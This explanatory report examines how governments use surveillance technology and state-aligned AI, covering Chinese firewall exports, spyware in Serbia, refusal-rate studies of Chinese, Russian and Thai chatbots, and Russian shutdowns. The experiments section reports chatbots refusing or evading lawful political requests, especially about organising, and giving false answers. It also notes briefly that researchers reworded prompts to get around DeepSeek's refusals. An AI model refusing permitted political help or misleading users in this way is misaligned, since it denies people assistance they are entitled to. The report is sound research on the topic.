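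Internet providers install Geedge's equipment where traffic passes through their networks. It uses deep packet inspection, as Russia's 2019 system does, to identify traffic, and then blocks, slows or records it under rules that can differ by region. The operator can also find out which subscriber visited a site or used a virtual private network (VPN), a common way around blocking. OSnews' *China is selling its Great Firewall censorship tools to countries* quotes InterSecLab's list of capabilities, which includes tracking phones in real time, analysing traffic in an area during a protest, giving users reputation scores and infecting their devices with malware.

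Most of this is conventional interception. Lantern (2025), summarizing InterSecLab's findings, also lists machine-learning classifiers that sort traffic, which are AI in a narrow sense. A reputation score doesn't require AI, since a program could add points for each forbidden site someone visits.

Investigators checked the files in several ways. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025), a study of Pakistan, matched meetings described in the files with public information. Wu noticed that many of the mentors and students named in MESA's own account of its history are also recorded as having written Geedge's code. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) extracted 6.9 million domain names and compared them with the lists researchers use to measure censorship.

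The most demanding check of the leak came in August 2026, when Ablove, Walker and colleagues presented the first analysis of the code itself in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*. According to Risky Business' *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, they found overlaps with the Great Firewall and concluded that China uses a Geedge device as one of the Firewall's three known filtering systems. It would be very hard to forge so much code and make it fit a system that outsiders have studied for years.

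Even genuine leaked files can leave doubt about how equipment was used abroad. In Myanmar, the leaked documents place Geedge's hardware in the data centres of Frontiir, an internet provider with Danish, Norwegian and British investment. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Frontiir denied assisting censorship or surveillance. Network measurements are better evidence than documents of whether anyone switched the equipment on.

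InterSecLab writes that China promotes its approach to other countries as "digital sovereignty", but this is not evidence that officials in Ethiopia or Kazakhstan gave sovereignty as their reason for buying. The buyers gain limited independence because Geedge can test features in China and then add them through software updates, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road*.

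### Pakistan's two systems

Amnesty's study covers one system for interception and another for blocking. The first, the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS), lets officials listen to calls, read text messages, locate phones and see which websites people visit. The German company Utimaco made the software, and Datafusion, based in the United Arab Emirates, sold it with the monitoring centres where officials view the results. Amnesty traced shipments through trade records from 2014 to 2024.

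LIMS can monitor about 2 percent of the population, or more than 4 million people, at once. Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025) described this as an allegation that the authorities had been watching over 4 million citizens, but the figure measures capacity. Far fewer people could be under surveillance at any moment, and more could be watched over several years.

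Pakistani law requires a warrant for information held in LIMS, but Amnesty International found from court records that nobody had ever obtained one. Since 2024, intelligence officers above a certain rank have had unlimited access without a warrant. Telecoms companies must install the system as a condition of their licences, and insiders told Amnesty that "we cannot refuse requests for information if they come from the military". The licence condition and pressure from the army took away much of the companies' ability to refuse orders, without any use of AI.

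The second system, the Web Monitoring System, blocks websites. The telecommunications regulator invited bids in 2018, and the first version used technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company. It was supposed to search the web for keywords and block content that officials considered immoral, but only the blocking worked well.

Geedge supplied the second version. One of its internal documents, dated 8 December 2023, lists the system at an international gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges and a cable landing station, with 650,000 web addresses on its list. Early on, the system reused Sandvine's equipment and American hardware from Niagara Networks for tapping fibre-optic cables. Trade records show a Chinese state-owned company shipping servers to a Pakistani firm, and similar-looking servers appear in screenshots from Pakistan. The match is useful evidence but not proof, because other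 customers could also have bought this commercial model.

The leak and the trade records together are strong evidence of what the authorities installed. There is less evidence about whom they targeted, because interception inside a telephone network leaves no trace on the phone. Much of it comes from interviews. For example, *Authorities’ surveillance capabilities, including online*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites interviews in which journalists told Amnesty of intercepted calls and attempts to hack their accounts.

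Nothing Amnesty describes in either system needs AI. The authorities' stated reason for the blocking system is immorality, not sovereignty. They never put the second version out to public tender, which might have required them to state a purpose.

### Phones in Serbian police stations

Serbia, a candidate for EU membership, declares itself militarily neutral and keeps close ties with Russia and China. In February 2024, Serbian traffic police stopped Slaviša Milanov, an independent journalist, and took him to a police station, where he switched off his phone and left it at reception. When he got it back, its data and wi-fi settings had changed, and he asked Amnesty's Security Lab to examine it.

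According to Amnesty International's *A Digital Prison* (2024), the lab found that officers had unlocked the phone with a tool from Cellebrite, an Israeli company that sells police forces equipment for opening phones and copying their contents. They had then installed previously unknown spyware, which Amnesty named NoviSpy. It can take screenshots and turn on the microphone or camera.

| Time, 21 February 2024 | Event in the phone's logs |
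|---|---|
| 11:31 | A crash typical of Cellebrite's unlocking tool |
| 11:53 | A restart, by which time officers appear to have had the passcode |
| 11:56 | Permission to install apps from a file |
| 12:40 | NoviSpy tries to contact its server |
| 12:48 | Someone copies a Cellebrite program to the phone, probably to extract data |

Amnesty International attributes NoviSpy to the BIA, Serbia's security and intelligence agency, with high confidence. NoviSpy's server had an internet address in the BIA's range, and in several cases BIA officers were interviewing a device's owner when it was infected. A phone number in the software's settings also appears to belong to a BIA employee who had discussed testing an Italian company's spyware in 2012. Amnesty could not tell whether the BIA wrote NoviSpy itself or had another organisation do so.

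A reviewer from Human Rights Watch judged the methods sound, although he saw only the report, not the original data. Google confirmed from its own evidence that the apps were malicious and found more infected phones.

Other findings are less certain. BIA officers took away an environmental activist's unlocked phone, and its logs show attempts to install apps. Android's security check blocked at least one attempt, so no copy remained to show that the app was NoviSpy. Amnesty also found servers for another spyware product, Predator, on a state-owned Serbian network, but found no victims. It is also unclear how widely NoviSpy was used. Two copies installed about a month apart had the user numbers 621 and 644, which suggests operators prepared more than 20 copies in that time. They may not have used them all, and Amnesty accepts that some could have been for legitimate criminal investigations.

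Unlocking a phone and installing spyware on it does not require AI. Cellebrite sells an AI-powered program, Pathfinder, which combines data from many phones and could help police map a protest movement. But a phone's logs can show only that police copied its data, not how they analysed it.

The BIA called the allegations absurd, insisted it obeyed the law and accused Amnesty of working for outside interests, according to Tanjug's *BIA* (2024). Beta Briefing's *Interior Ministry* (2024) reported that the interior minister called the findings an attack on Serbia's security practice. His ministry said it used forensic tools only as the criminal procedure code allows, according to Telegraf's *Ministry of Interior reacts to Amnesty International report about forensic tools*. That defence fits one of Amnesty's cases, in which officers showed an activist a written order before searching his phone,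 but not Milanov's, because nobody asked for his passcode or told him of a search.

These officials appealed to law, security and the danger of foreign influence, but not to technological sovereignty. That argument would have been awkward, because Norway had donated the Cellebrite equipment to help Serbia fight crime and meet EU standards. The Norwegian embassy halted delivery in 2018 because it feared that sensitive data might reach the wrong people, but allowed it in 2019 after Serbia's interior ministry promised to cooperate on information security. Norway's foreign ministry later called the alleged misuse "alarming".

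Amnesty linked attacks on two think-tank activists to Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. NSO would not discuss its customers but described Serbia as "a significantly democratic and free country". Cellebrite said that its products do not install malware, which is compatible with Amnesty's account that officers opened the phones with Cellebrite and then installed NoviSpy themselves. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) records that Cellebrite announced on 25 February 2025 that it had stopped "relevant customers" from using its products.

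SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025) reports that Amnesty had meanwhile found traces of Cellebrite on the phone of a student activist whom the authorities held on 25 December, about a week after the first report. In September 2026, protesting students said that spyware had targeted 14 more phones, and the BIA dismissed the claim as "trivial sensationalism", according to Beta Briefing's *BIA* (2026). If the students are right, surveillance continued after Cellebrite withdrew.

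The surveillance frightened some activists, who told Amnesty that they had lowered their profile or given up activism after learning of it. But anti-government protests that began in November 2024 were still going on the following April (Moratti, 2025, *Entering the Serbian digital prison*). Forensic evidence can show whom officials targeted, but not how much larger the protests would have been without the spyware.

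### Foreign suppliers and missing cases

These investigations show governments using surveillance technology from abroad. German, Emirati, Canadian, American and Chinese companies supplied Pakistan, and Serbia used Israeli tools. Geedge itself used a licensing component from the French company Thales. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025), Amnesty maintains that Geedge's systems won't run without it, and Thales denies this. There is much less evidence for the common claim that governments call these systems sovereign, because the reasons the buyers gave on record are immorality, crime and security.

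These methods also overstate how much of the technology is foreign. Customs records list only goods that cross a border. Newsrooms in Canada, Germany and Austria helped analyse the Geedge leak, and they had good reason to look for companies from their own countries. When a ministry's own engineers write the software, there may be no shipment to trace and no vendor whose files can leak. Investigators found NoviSpy, apparently a Serbian product, because activists handed in their phones, and older copies show that its development had begun by 2018.

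Amnesty examined the phones of activists who already suspected surveillance, so the share with spyware doesn't show how common it is in Serbia as a whole. Activists in a more repressive country may have no local group to ask for help, or may be too afraid to contact one. A country may therefore have many documented cases because its civil society is unusually active rather than because surveillance is unusually heavy.

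These cases suggest that foreign suppliers are a weak check on a power grab. Cellebrite acted more than five years after the equipment arrived, and only after outsiders had published evidence of misuse. Pakistan moved from a Canadian supplier to a Chinese one and kept using some of the Canadian equipment.

### What AI companies can see

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, which gives them evidence that other investigators lack. The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, probably Chinese, that had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for a suspected surveillance tool. The users claimed that the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Says AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT “Seem to Originate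 from China”*.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes users apparently linked to Chinese government bodies who asked for help planning surveillance and profiling critics. Some wanted project plans for a "probe" that would search X, Facebook and other platforms for political, ethnic or religious content. They said they were working for a government client, but they did not use OpenAI's models for the monitoring itself, according to Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project*.

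OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a covert influence case in which accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, wrote and translated social media posts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes another, in which users who ran invented American and Chinese immigrant personas asked for code to automate logins. These cases show that propagandists use AI, but they are not evidence that police use it to find opponents.

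The surveillance cases are good evidence that someone wanted AI-assisted monitoring, but weaker evidence that it worked. Sales pitches may exaggerate, and OpenAI has to infer who is behind an account. OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish while promoting what it calls "democratic AI". Banned users may simply switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed to a group OpenAI had already disrupted, and describes other users who were looking into automation with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

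When a government runs a model on its own computers, no foreign company can read the requests. That protects state secrets, but if the police ask the model to profile the government's critics, outsiders will probably learn of it only from a leak.

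## Experiments: state-backed chatbots and public reactions to sovereignty appeals

Outsiders rarely learn what police ask a government's own AI, but researchers can test chatbots that are open to the public by putting the same question to several models, or by changing one detail and asking again. Much of this research concerns Chinese models, which private companies build under state rules. There is less evidence about models that governments own or fund.

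### The same request in a different country

Gazzetta, a media research lab, asked DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini about five situations that Chinese workers face, such as illegal overtime and a protest by delivery drivers. Just Security dates the test to November 2025. According to Gazzetta's *DeepSeek's double life*, DeepSeek gave the most useful advice. It explained how to recruit colleagues, agree on demands and protect representatives from retaliation, while ChatGPT recommended an organisation that had closed years earlier. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek directly how to strike, it displayed an answer, deleted it and suggested changing the subject. The researchers had to reword their questions to get its advice. Gazzetta gave no refusal rates and found that the same question could get different answers, so its test illustrates how the chatbots can respond but does not establish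 how often they respond that way.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

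These refusal rates depend heavily on the questions. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used mostly harmless material from Wikipedia and found that DeepSeek refused less than 3 percent of the time, compared with 3.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Because models from different countries differ in many ways besides their governments, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, changed only the places named in their requests. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. A request about pension reform, for instance, named Chengdu and Xi'an in one version, Paris and Toulouse in another, and two invented towns in a third.

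| Where the request was set | Refusals by four Chinese models | Refusals by four American models |
|---|---|---|
| China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| A foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0% |
| An invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models were clearly more sensitive to politics in China than to politics elsewhere. The American models showed a smaller gap of the same kind, so a gap alone doesn't prove that a government controls a model.

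The Chinese models also refused requests to organise other people 27 percentage points more often than solitary tasks such as writing a statement. Criticising the government raised the refusal rate by only 15 points. The models refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Like China's social media censors, they restricted organising more than criticism, but they were less selective and refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. That figure is an average across all three settings, so the rate for criticism of the Chinese government was probably higher.

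The figures above come from requests in English, where the gap between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was 62 points. In Chinese, it was about 20. One reason is that 23 percent of the models' political answers in Chinese were evasive, for example sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting these answers as refusals narrowed the difference between the languages but didn't remove it. Since most people in China would ask in Chinese, the English results probably exaggerate how differently the models treat domestic and foreign politics in everyday use.

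### Three routes into a model

A government can influence a model through the text it is trained on, later tuning that teaches it how to respond, or filters that check questions and answers. China's internet regulator has used at least two of these methods. Pan and Xu quote its report on a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan adopted stricter rules for collecting training text and other companies improved their software for blocking sensitive content.

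Filters are the easiest to detect. An answer that vanishes after it appears, as DeepSeek's did, suggests that separate software removed it. An error message, or the same stock reply to many different questions, also suggests a filter. If a company has published a model, researchers can also run it on their own computers without the company's filters. Any refusals that remain must come from the model itself.

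Tuning can make a model refuse to discuss a subject it is able to discuss. Liu and colleagues asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three of the models always did so, and they correctly labelled 95 percent of the purely critical requests as involving no organising. An inability to tell criticism from organising therefore doesn't explain why they refused such requests. This test can't show whether tuning or filters caused the refusals, and to find out, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after tuning.

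Training text is more likely to make a chatbot's answers favour a government than to make it refuse to answer. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web text of the kind developers use for training. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with material the Chinese state had scripted or selected. That was 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia.

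The researchers trained an open American model, Llama 2, on additional state-scripted news to see how this would affect its answers. After 6,400 articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The original model's answer described China as an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 articles, the answer described it as a democracy. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect, so the language alone doesn't explain the change.

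This route can also affect models whose developers have no connection to the government. Waight and colleagues tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in the languages of 37 countries. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than answers in English. This is only a correlation, and the tests date from 2023 and 2024. But Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from Chinese state media substantially more often, which suggests that they have absorbed more of it.

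Pan and Xu compared responses in Chinese and English to test whether training text could explain the refusals. If it were the main cause, Chinese models should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. Deliberate restriction by companies fits these results better than training text alone, although the study can't prove that regulation caused the restriction.

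### Models from Russia and Southeast Asia

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models about 2,371 political figures, in six languages. The two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, which is made by the state-controlled bank Sberbank, had very high refusal rates in Russian and refused most often about people born in Russia. They often gave stock replies, which suggests the use of filters. The versions tested were from late 2024, so the restrictions came before the 2026 law that requires models to conform to "traditional" values.

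The results don't show whom the restrictions protect. People born in Russia include both President Putin and his opponents, and refusing to discuss an imprisoned dissident helps Putin in a way that refusing to discuss Putin himself may not. Some refusals may also not have resulted from restrictions, because the researchers counted answers in which a model said it did not know the person as refusals.

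In Thailand, the state research agency NECTEC and three other developers have each released a model under the national ThaiLLM programme. The Nation's *ThaiLLM launched to strengthen Thailand's national AI capacity* lists keeping government and personal data in the country among ThaiLLM's strengths. Freedom House researchers expected Thai models to absorb the country's restrictions on criticising the monarchy. A Thai safety test shows how this could happen.

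*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with 1,954 prompts that the researchers considered malicious. One harm category covers content that risks "offending or destabilizing reverence for the monarchy". A model therefore gets a better safety score by refusing such requests, and a developer who trains for a high score will make the model more deferential. The researchers withheld the 65 monarchy prompts from publication to comply with Thai regulations, so outsiders can't easily check whether any of them were ordinary political questions.

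The 24 models included Thai ones such as Typhoon and OpenThaiGPT, but not NECTEC's Pathumma. The published averages combine results on the monarchy, border disputes, Covid-19 and etiquette, so they don't show how the models handled criticism of the king. Any test of this would need foreign models for comparison, because *AI and Forbidden Knowledge in the Context of Thailand* found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini also gave cautious answers about the monarchy and political dissent.

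*OpenThai2.0* builds on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so it may carry the Chinese government's restrictions. Researchers could ask both models the same questions about Thai and Chinese politics to see what the Thai developers changed.

In Vietnam, the tech company FPT announced a $400 million investment in AI infrastructure in 2025, and a member of the ruling party's Politburo said state investment in AI affirmed the country's "historical sovereignty". Just Security reports that Vietnamese rules require chatbots, foreign or domestic, to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive topics. These rules don't establish how the models behave. Researchers could measure that with Liu's method, by asking chatbots for help with the same petition in Hanoi and in Manila.

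### Local values or protection for the ruler

Defenders of national models can fairly reply that every model reflects its makers. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compares how 19 models describe 3,991 prominent people. Models from Western countries, China, Russia and Arabic-speaking countries differed in whom they described favorably, and American models also differed from one another. Noels and colleagues found that Google's Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, most often refused requests about people from the United States and other developed countries. So a government can reasonably object to Californian companies deciding what its citizens' chatbots will discuss.

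Some local rules also have no obvious connection to a ruler. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of AI safety in Southeast Asian cultures, includes a request for a blog post telling people in Myanmar that criticising Buddhism is acceptable. Its annotators classed the request as harmful. That rule restricts speech, but it doesn't single out criticism of the government.

Researchers could test whether a model protects an incumbent by asking it to write the same criticism of the president, the main opposition leader, the previous president and a foreign leader. A model that refuses only to criticize the president is protecting the incumbent, whatever its developers intended, while one that refuses all four requests is cautious about politics. Repeating the test after a change of government would show whether the protection passes to the new president.

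Thailand is a harder case because the king does not hold executive power and so is not an incumbent in the sense used here. But the Move Forward party won the most seats in the 2023 election, and the Constitutional Court dissolved it in 2024 over its campaign to amend the law against insulting the monarchy. A chatbot that refused to discuss amending that law would restrict debate about an election issue, even if its developers only wanted it to respect the king. The law is already used against online expression, which accounted for 55 percent of documented cases between November 2020 and July 2026, according to FIDH, a human rights federation.

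Officials may also press a foreign company to protect an incumbent. Nover's *A warning from India* recounts that an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law in 2024 after Gemini answered that some experts considered Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies "fascist". India's Press Information Bureau now presents home-grown AI as part of the country's "technological sovereignty". Asking Indian models the same question about Modi and his rivals would show whether their answers protect him more than Gemini's did.

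### Do appeals to sovereignty win support?

Governments may have been able to get the same powers without mentioning sovereignty. A survey experiment could test whether appealing to it increases public support. Researchers would describe the same camera network to everyone but randomly vary the reason given for it, such as independence from foreign suppliers, a foreign threat or crime. One group would get no reason. Any difference in support between the groups would be due to the reason given.

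*Facial Recognition* (2020), a survey rather than an experiment, found that 52 percent of respondents in China supported government surveillance, compared with 44 percent in Britain, 34 percent in Germany and 31 percent in the United States. Chinese respondents were the least worried about terrorism, so fear of terrorism can't explain why their support was the highest. Only 13 percent of them said their government had misused surveillance in the past, compared with 54 percent of Americans, though some Chinese respondents may have been afraid to report misuse.

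The survey did not test appeals to AI sovereignty, so it does not estimate how much they help a government. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026) notes that researchers have done little research even on how digital sovereignty affects the software people choose at work.

An experiment would have to be fairly large. If 44 percent of people support a camera network when they hear no reason for it, and an appeal to sovereignty raises that to 49 percent, researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to include people who distrust the government, because it gains little support from an appeal that pleases only its existing supporters.

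### From answers to behaviour

The chatbot tests measure what models write, and a chatbot's refusal to answer a question does not by itself keep a government in power. There is good evidence that AI-written messages can change opinions. *LLMs are ideological chameleons* cites research in which they were about as persuasive as messages written by people. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* notes that research on how chatbots affect decisions such as voting has only just begun. Showing that a state-backed model protects an incumbent would require evidence that people who use it become less likely to join a protest, sign a petition or vote for the opposition.

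Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to use either a state-backed chatbot or a foreign one for several months, then compare what each group learns and does. In a repressive country this could endanger the volunteers, since the company would have a record of their questions. The effect would depend on whether people could switch to another chatbot. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so when DeepSeek refuses to help, users there have fewer alternatives than users in a country where every major chatbot is available.

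## Russia and Iran: control through separation from the global internet

A government that can cut its country off from the global internet can decide which chatbots, messengers and news sites its citizens can use. Russia and Iran spent years preparing to do this, and in 2026 they shut down internet access for weeks at a time. Both countries were also under attack from abroad, so it is hard to tell how much of this was for national defence and how much was to keep the government in power.

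### Russia: from blocked sites to approved sites

The "sovereign internet" law of 2019 put government filtering equipment inside Russian providers' networks. At first officials mainly used it to block particular sites. They have since moved towards whitelists, which allow only state-approved services to work during a shutdown. In September 2025 the Digital Development Ministry published a register of services that would keep running when mobile internet was off. It included the government services portal, Yandex and Max, a state-backed messenger made by VK.

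By April 2026 officials had completely blocked WhatsApp and Telegram (Kolomychenko, *Who Is Responsible for the Demise of the Russian Internet?*, 2026), which left Max with little competition. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, a Ukrainian organisation, warns that Max exposes its users to almost total surveillance. This warning is about what the state could read and isn't evidence of how often it does so.

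The government now has to police the sites on its whitelist and find computing capacity to support it. In August 2026 the ministry began to act against approved sites that carried banned content, such as advertisements for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026). Meduza's *Putin clears the way for state takeovers of noncompliant data centers* (2026) reports that on 2 November Putin ordered private data centres to reserve a tenth of their capacity for the state, and that the minister told operators the government would use it to support whitelists.

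A law of February 2026 lets Russia's FSB order communications shutdowns. The bill originally let the agency suspend communications "to protect citizens and the state from emerging security threats", according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia prepares legal ground for Iran-style communication blackouts*. Before the final vote, legislators removed the reference to security threats and changed the FSB's "requests" to binding "requirements", according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Passes Bill Giving FSB Authority to Shut Down Internet* (2026). A deputy minister had said some of the wording was deliberately vague, to "confuse enemies". The lower house passed the bill by 393 votes to 13.

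The final text requires providers to cut service when the FSB demands it, in cases the president sets out by decree. RFE/RL's *Putin Signs New Measure Tightening FSB Control Over Russian Internet* notes that the president need not give a reason and that providers are no longer liable for the interruption. The decree can apparently be secret, since the journalist Farida Rustamova reported that the FSB was already acting on a secret one from August 2025.

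The statute that gives the Russian state its most drastic power over the internet ended up with less justification than it started with. Officials justified another restriction, a ban on voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, as a way to fight fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia says it's fighting scammers*. Sovereignty helped to justify the equipment in 2019, but by 2026 the government could extend its power by citing drones or fraud, or without giving a reason.

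### Were the drones a pretext?

The main public reason for the shutdowns is that Ukrainian drones use Russian mobile networks to find their targets. The danger is real. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with more than a hundred drones, and shutdowns spread quickly afterwards. Russia.Post's *Digest of Russian media* cites a count of 655 shutdowns in Russia that June, compared with 296 worldwide in all of 2024, although the two counts may define shutdowns differently.

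The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June* compares 200 shutdowns with 263 confirmed drone attacks between 1 May and 18 June 2025. Of the shutdowns, 78 coincided with an attack, compared with about 13 if both had fallen at random across some 85 regions and 49 days. Some of the difference may arise because both became more common in June, but drones probably still account for a good share of the shutdowns. The other 122 did not coincide with an attack, and 26 regions lost mobile internet without any reported drones. This seems to weaken the official explanation that the shutdowns are a defence against drones, though some may have followed warnings of attacks that never came. It is less clear whether the shutdowns stopped any drones. One Russian official called them fairly effective, while a Ukrainian aviation expert doubted that long-range drones rely on mobile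 internet.

Drone attacks explain the outages in Moscow less well. In March 2026 the capital lost mobile internet for nearly three weeks, far longer than any drone raid. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Financial Times, linked outages in Moscow to fears of an attempt on Putin's life. *The Paradox of Russia's Internet Shutdowns* (Asmolov, 2026) suggests that the authorities were also testing their ability to suspend connections and getting people used to conditional access.

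Kolomychenko offers an institutional explanation. For years, technical departments of the FSB oversaw the Russian internet. In mid-2025 the FSB's Second Service, which fights terrorism and also persecutes dissidents, took over. It had failed to prevent the 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City concert hall, which killed 151 people, and media reports said that the attackers had planned it on Telegram. The Second Service has a legitimate reason to restrict a messenger that terrorists use, and the same restriction hampers the opposition. A shutdown may therefore not have a single motive.

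### Faces in the Moscow metro

A government can shut down a network without AI, but it needs AI to pick out individual faces among commuters on Moscow's scale. The city had more than 220,000 cameras by 2022, though it is uncertain how many of them recognise faces. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) reports that all of them did from September 2020, while EUAA's *Surveillance of the population* cites a 2024 report that only a third of about 230,000 were connected to the facial recognition system.

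On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protest. Police found pictures of the protest on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in them identified Glukhin, but within two days officers had his name and address. They arrested him at a metro station a week after the protest and, by his account, told him that the cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for protesting without advance notice. Russia requires notice for a solo protest only if it involves a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure was one.

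The police files do not mention facial recognition, and Russian law did not require officers to record its use. The European judges inferred that the police had used it because the government did not deny the claim, offered no other explanation for identifying Glukhin so quickly, and cited as a legal basis a decree on metro cameras that detect "target persons". The judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

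Cocito (2024) stresses that the judgment in *Glukhin v. Russia* does not forbid facial recognition as such. The court ruled only on Glukhin's treatment, and left room for police to use the technology under detailed rules and strong safeguards. The ruling was also unlikely to restrain Russian police, because Russia had ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

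Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* draws on more than 2,000 Moscow cases and finds that cameras played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Only a few of the cases directly mention an algorithm, so officers may have identified some people by eye. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, knows of at least 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters.

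AI contributes most clearly to arrests before a protest, the preventive repression in Dragu and Lupu's model. OVD-Info's data include 141 such detentions in 2022, and Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that 121 of them fell on three national holidays. In May of that year, officers in the metro stopped Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee on his way to an anti-war protest, and said that the facial recognition system had flagged him. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* reports that he had stood alone with an anti-war poster little more than a week earlier. Without the software, officers at a busy station would have had almost no chance of noticing him.

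Police also use the same cameras to find men for the army. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) cites reports that police detained at least seven men within a month after the system flagged them. By October 2025 the targets included men who had lawfully appealed against conscription, according to a rights group quoted in The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025). One was 19, and around 20 others were reportedly in the same conscription centre.

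The evidence that Russian officials used AI against opponents is therefore strong. But the decree behind the metro cameras, the Russian system that depended most on AI, was about transport security rather than technological sovereignty, and the system relied partly on American technology. The measures most closely connected to sovereignty needed little AI.

### Is Putin harder to remove?

OVD-Info's *Repression in Russia in 2025* (2026) records that arrests at protests fell by two-thirds in 2025, to fewer than in any other year of the war. Courts handed down three times as many political convictions as before the war, and the average sentence had risen from six years in 2021 to eight. This is roughly what Dragu and Lupu predict: fewer protests and more repression before they happen. But many activists had emigrated or were in prison, and long sentences also frighten people away from protesting,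 so the figures don't show how much of the fall in arrests was due to facial recognition.

The shutdowns may even have hurt Putin. Kolomychenko cites the state pollster VTsIOM, which found that Putin's approval rating fell by 7.3 percentage points in three months, though the shutdowns were not the only possible cause. Asmolov reports that internet regulation had become Russians' leading source of anxiety, causing about five times as much anxiety as drone attacks. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) describes complaints from regional governors and pro-war reporters, who rarely criticise the state. Putin's election managers resented the unpredictability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

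The outages also hurt the economy. Taxis, card payments, cash machines and deliveries stopped working, and shops sold more paper maps. The central bank partly attributed a $2.2 billion rise in cash in circulation in July 2025 to the outages, according to RBC-Ukraine. Concentrating the internet's infrastructure inside Russia, which was meant to protect the country, also left it more exposed to Ukrainian drones, as Kolomychenko has pointed out.

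Officials responded to some of these complaints. In directives published around the end of May 2026, Putin told the government and the FSB to keep health services, the state portal and electronic payments available during outages, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders FSB and Government to Make 'Critical Services' Available* (2026). A security proposal was also stopped, according to The Bell's *Runet gets a new boss*. It would have fined people automatically if a SIM card in their name connected to a VPN. But Prokopenko and Kolyandr (2026), in *Internet crackdown shows Russian system crumbling from within*, saw "no political consequences" from the Moscow shutdown.

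A less popular president is not necessarily easier to remove, because Russians have no competitive presidential election in which to act on their annoyance. The whitelist also lets officials cut off a rebellious city's access to the wider internet while its payments and hospitals keep working. This would help an incumbent in a crisis, but it has not yet been tested in one. The most serious recent threat to Putin came from inside the system, when the Wagner mercenary group marched towards Moscow in June 2023. Hundreds of thousands of surveillance cameras did not prevent the mutiny, which ended in a negotiated deal.

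### Iran: the night of 8 January

Iran has been building a national network since the early 2010s so that banks and ministries can keep working when officials cut the country off from the global internet. When the government restricted access during the war with Israel in June 2025, it cited Israeli cyberattacks. The threat was real, since hackers had just struck a major bank and a cryptocurrency exchange. According to Just Security, a scientist working on the national AI platform announced in March 2025 told reporters that it too would work even if Iran were completely disconnected. Domestic AI could make disconnection less disruptive, because businesses and officials would depend less on foreign services.

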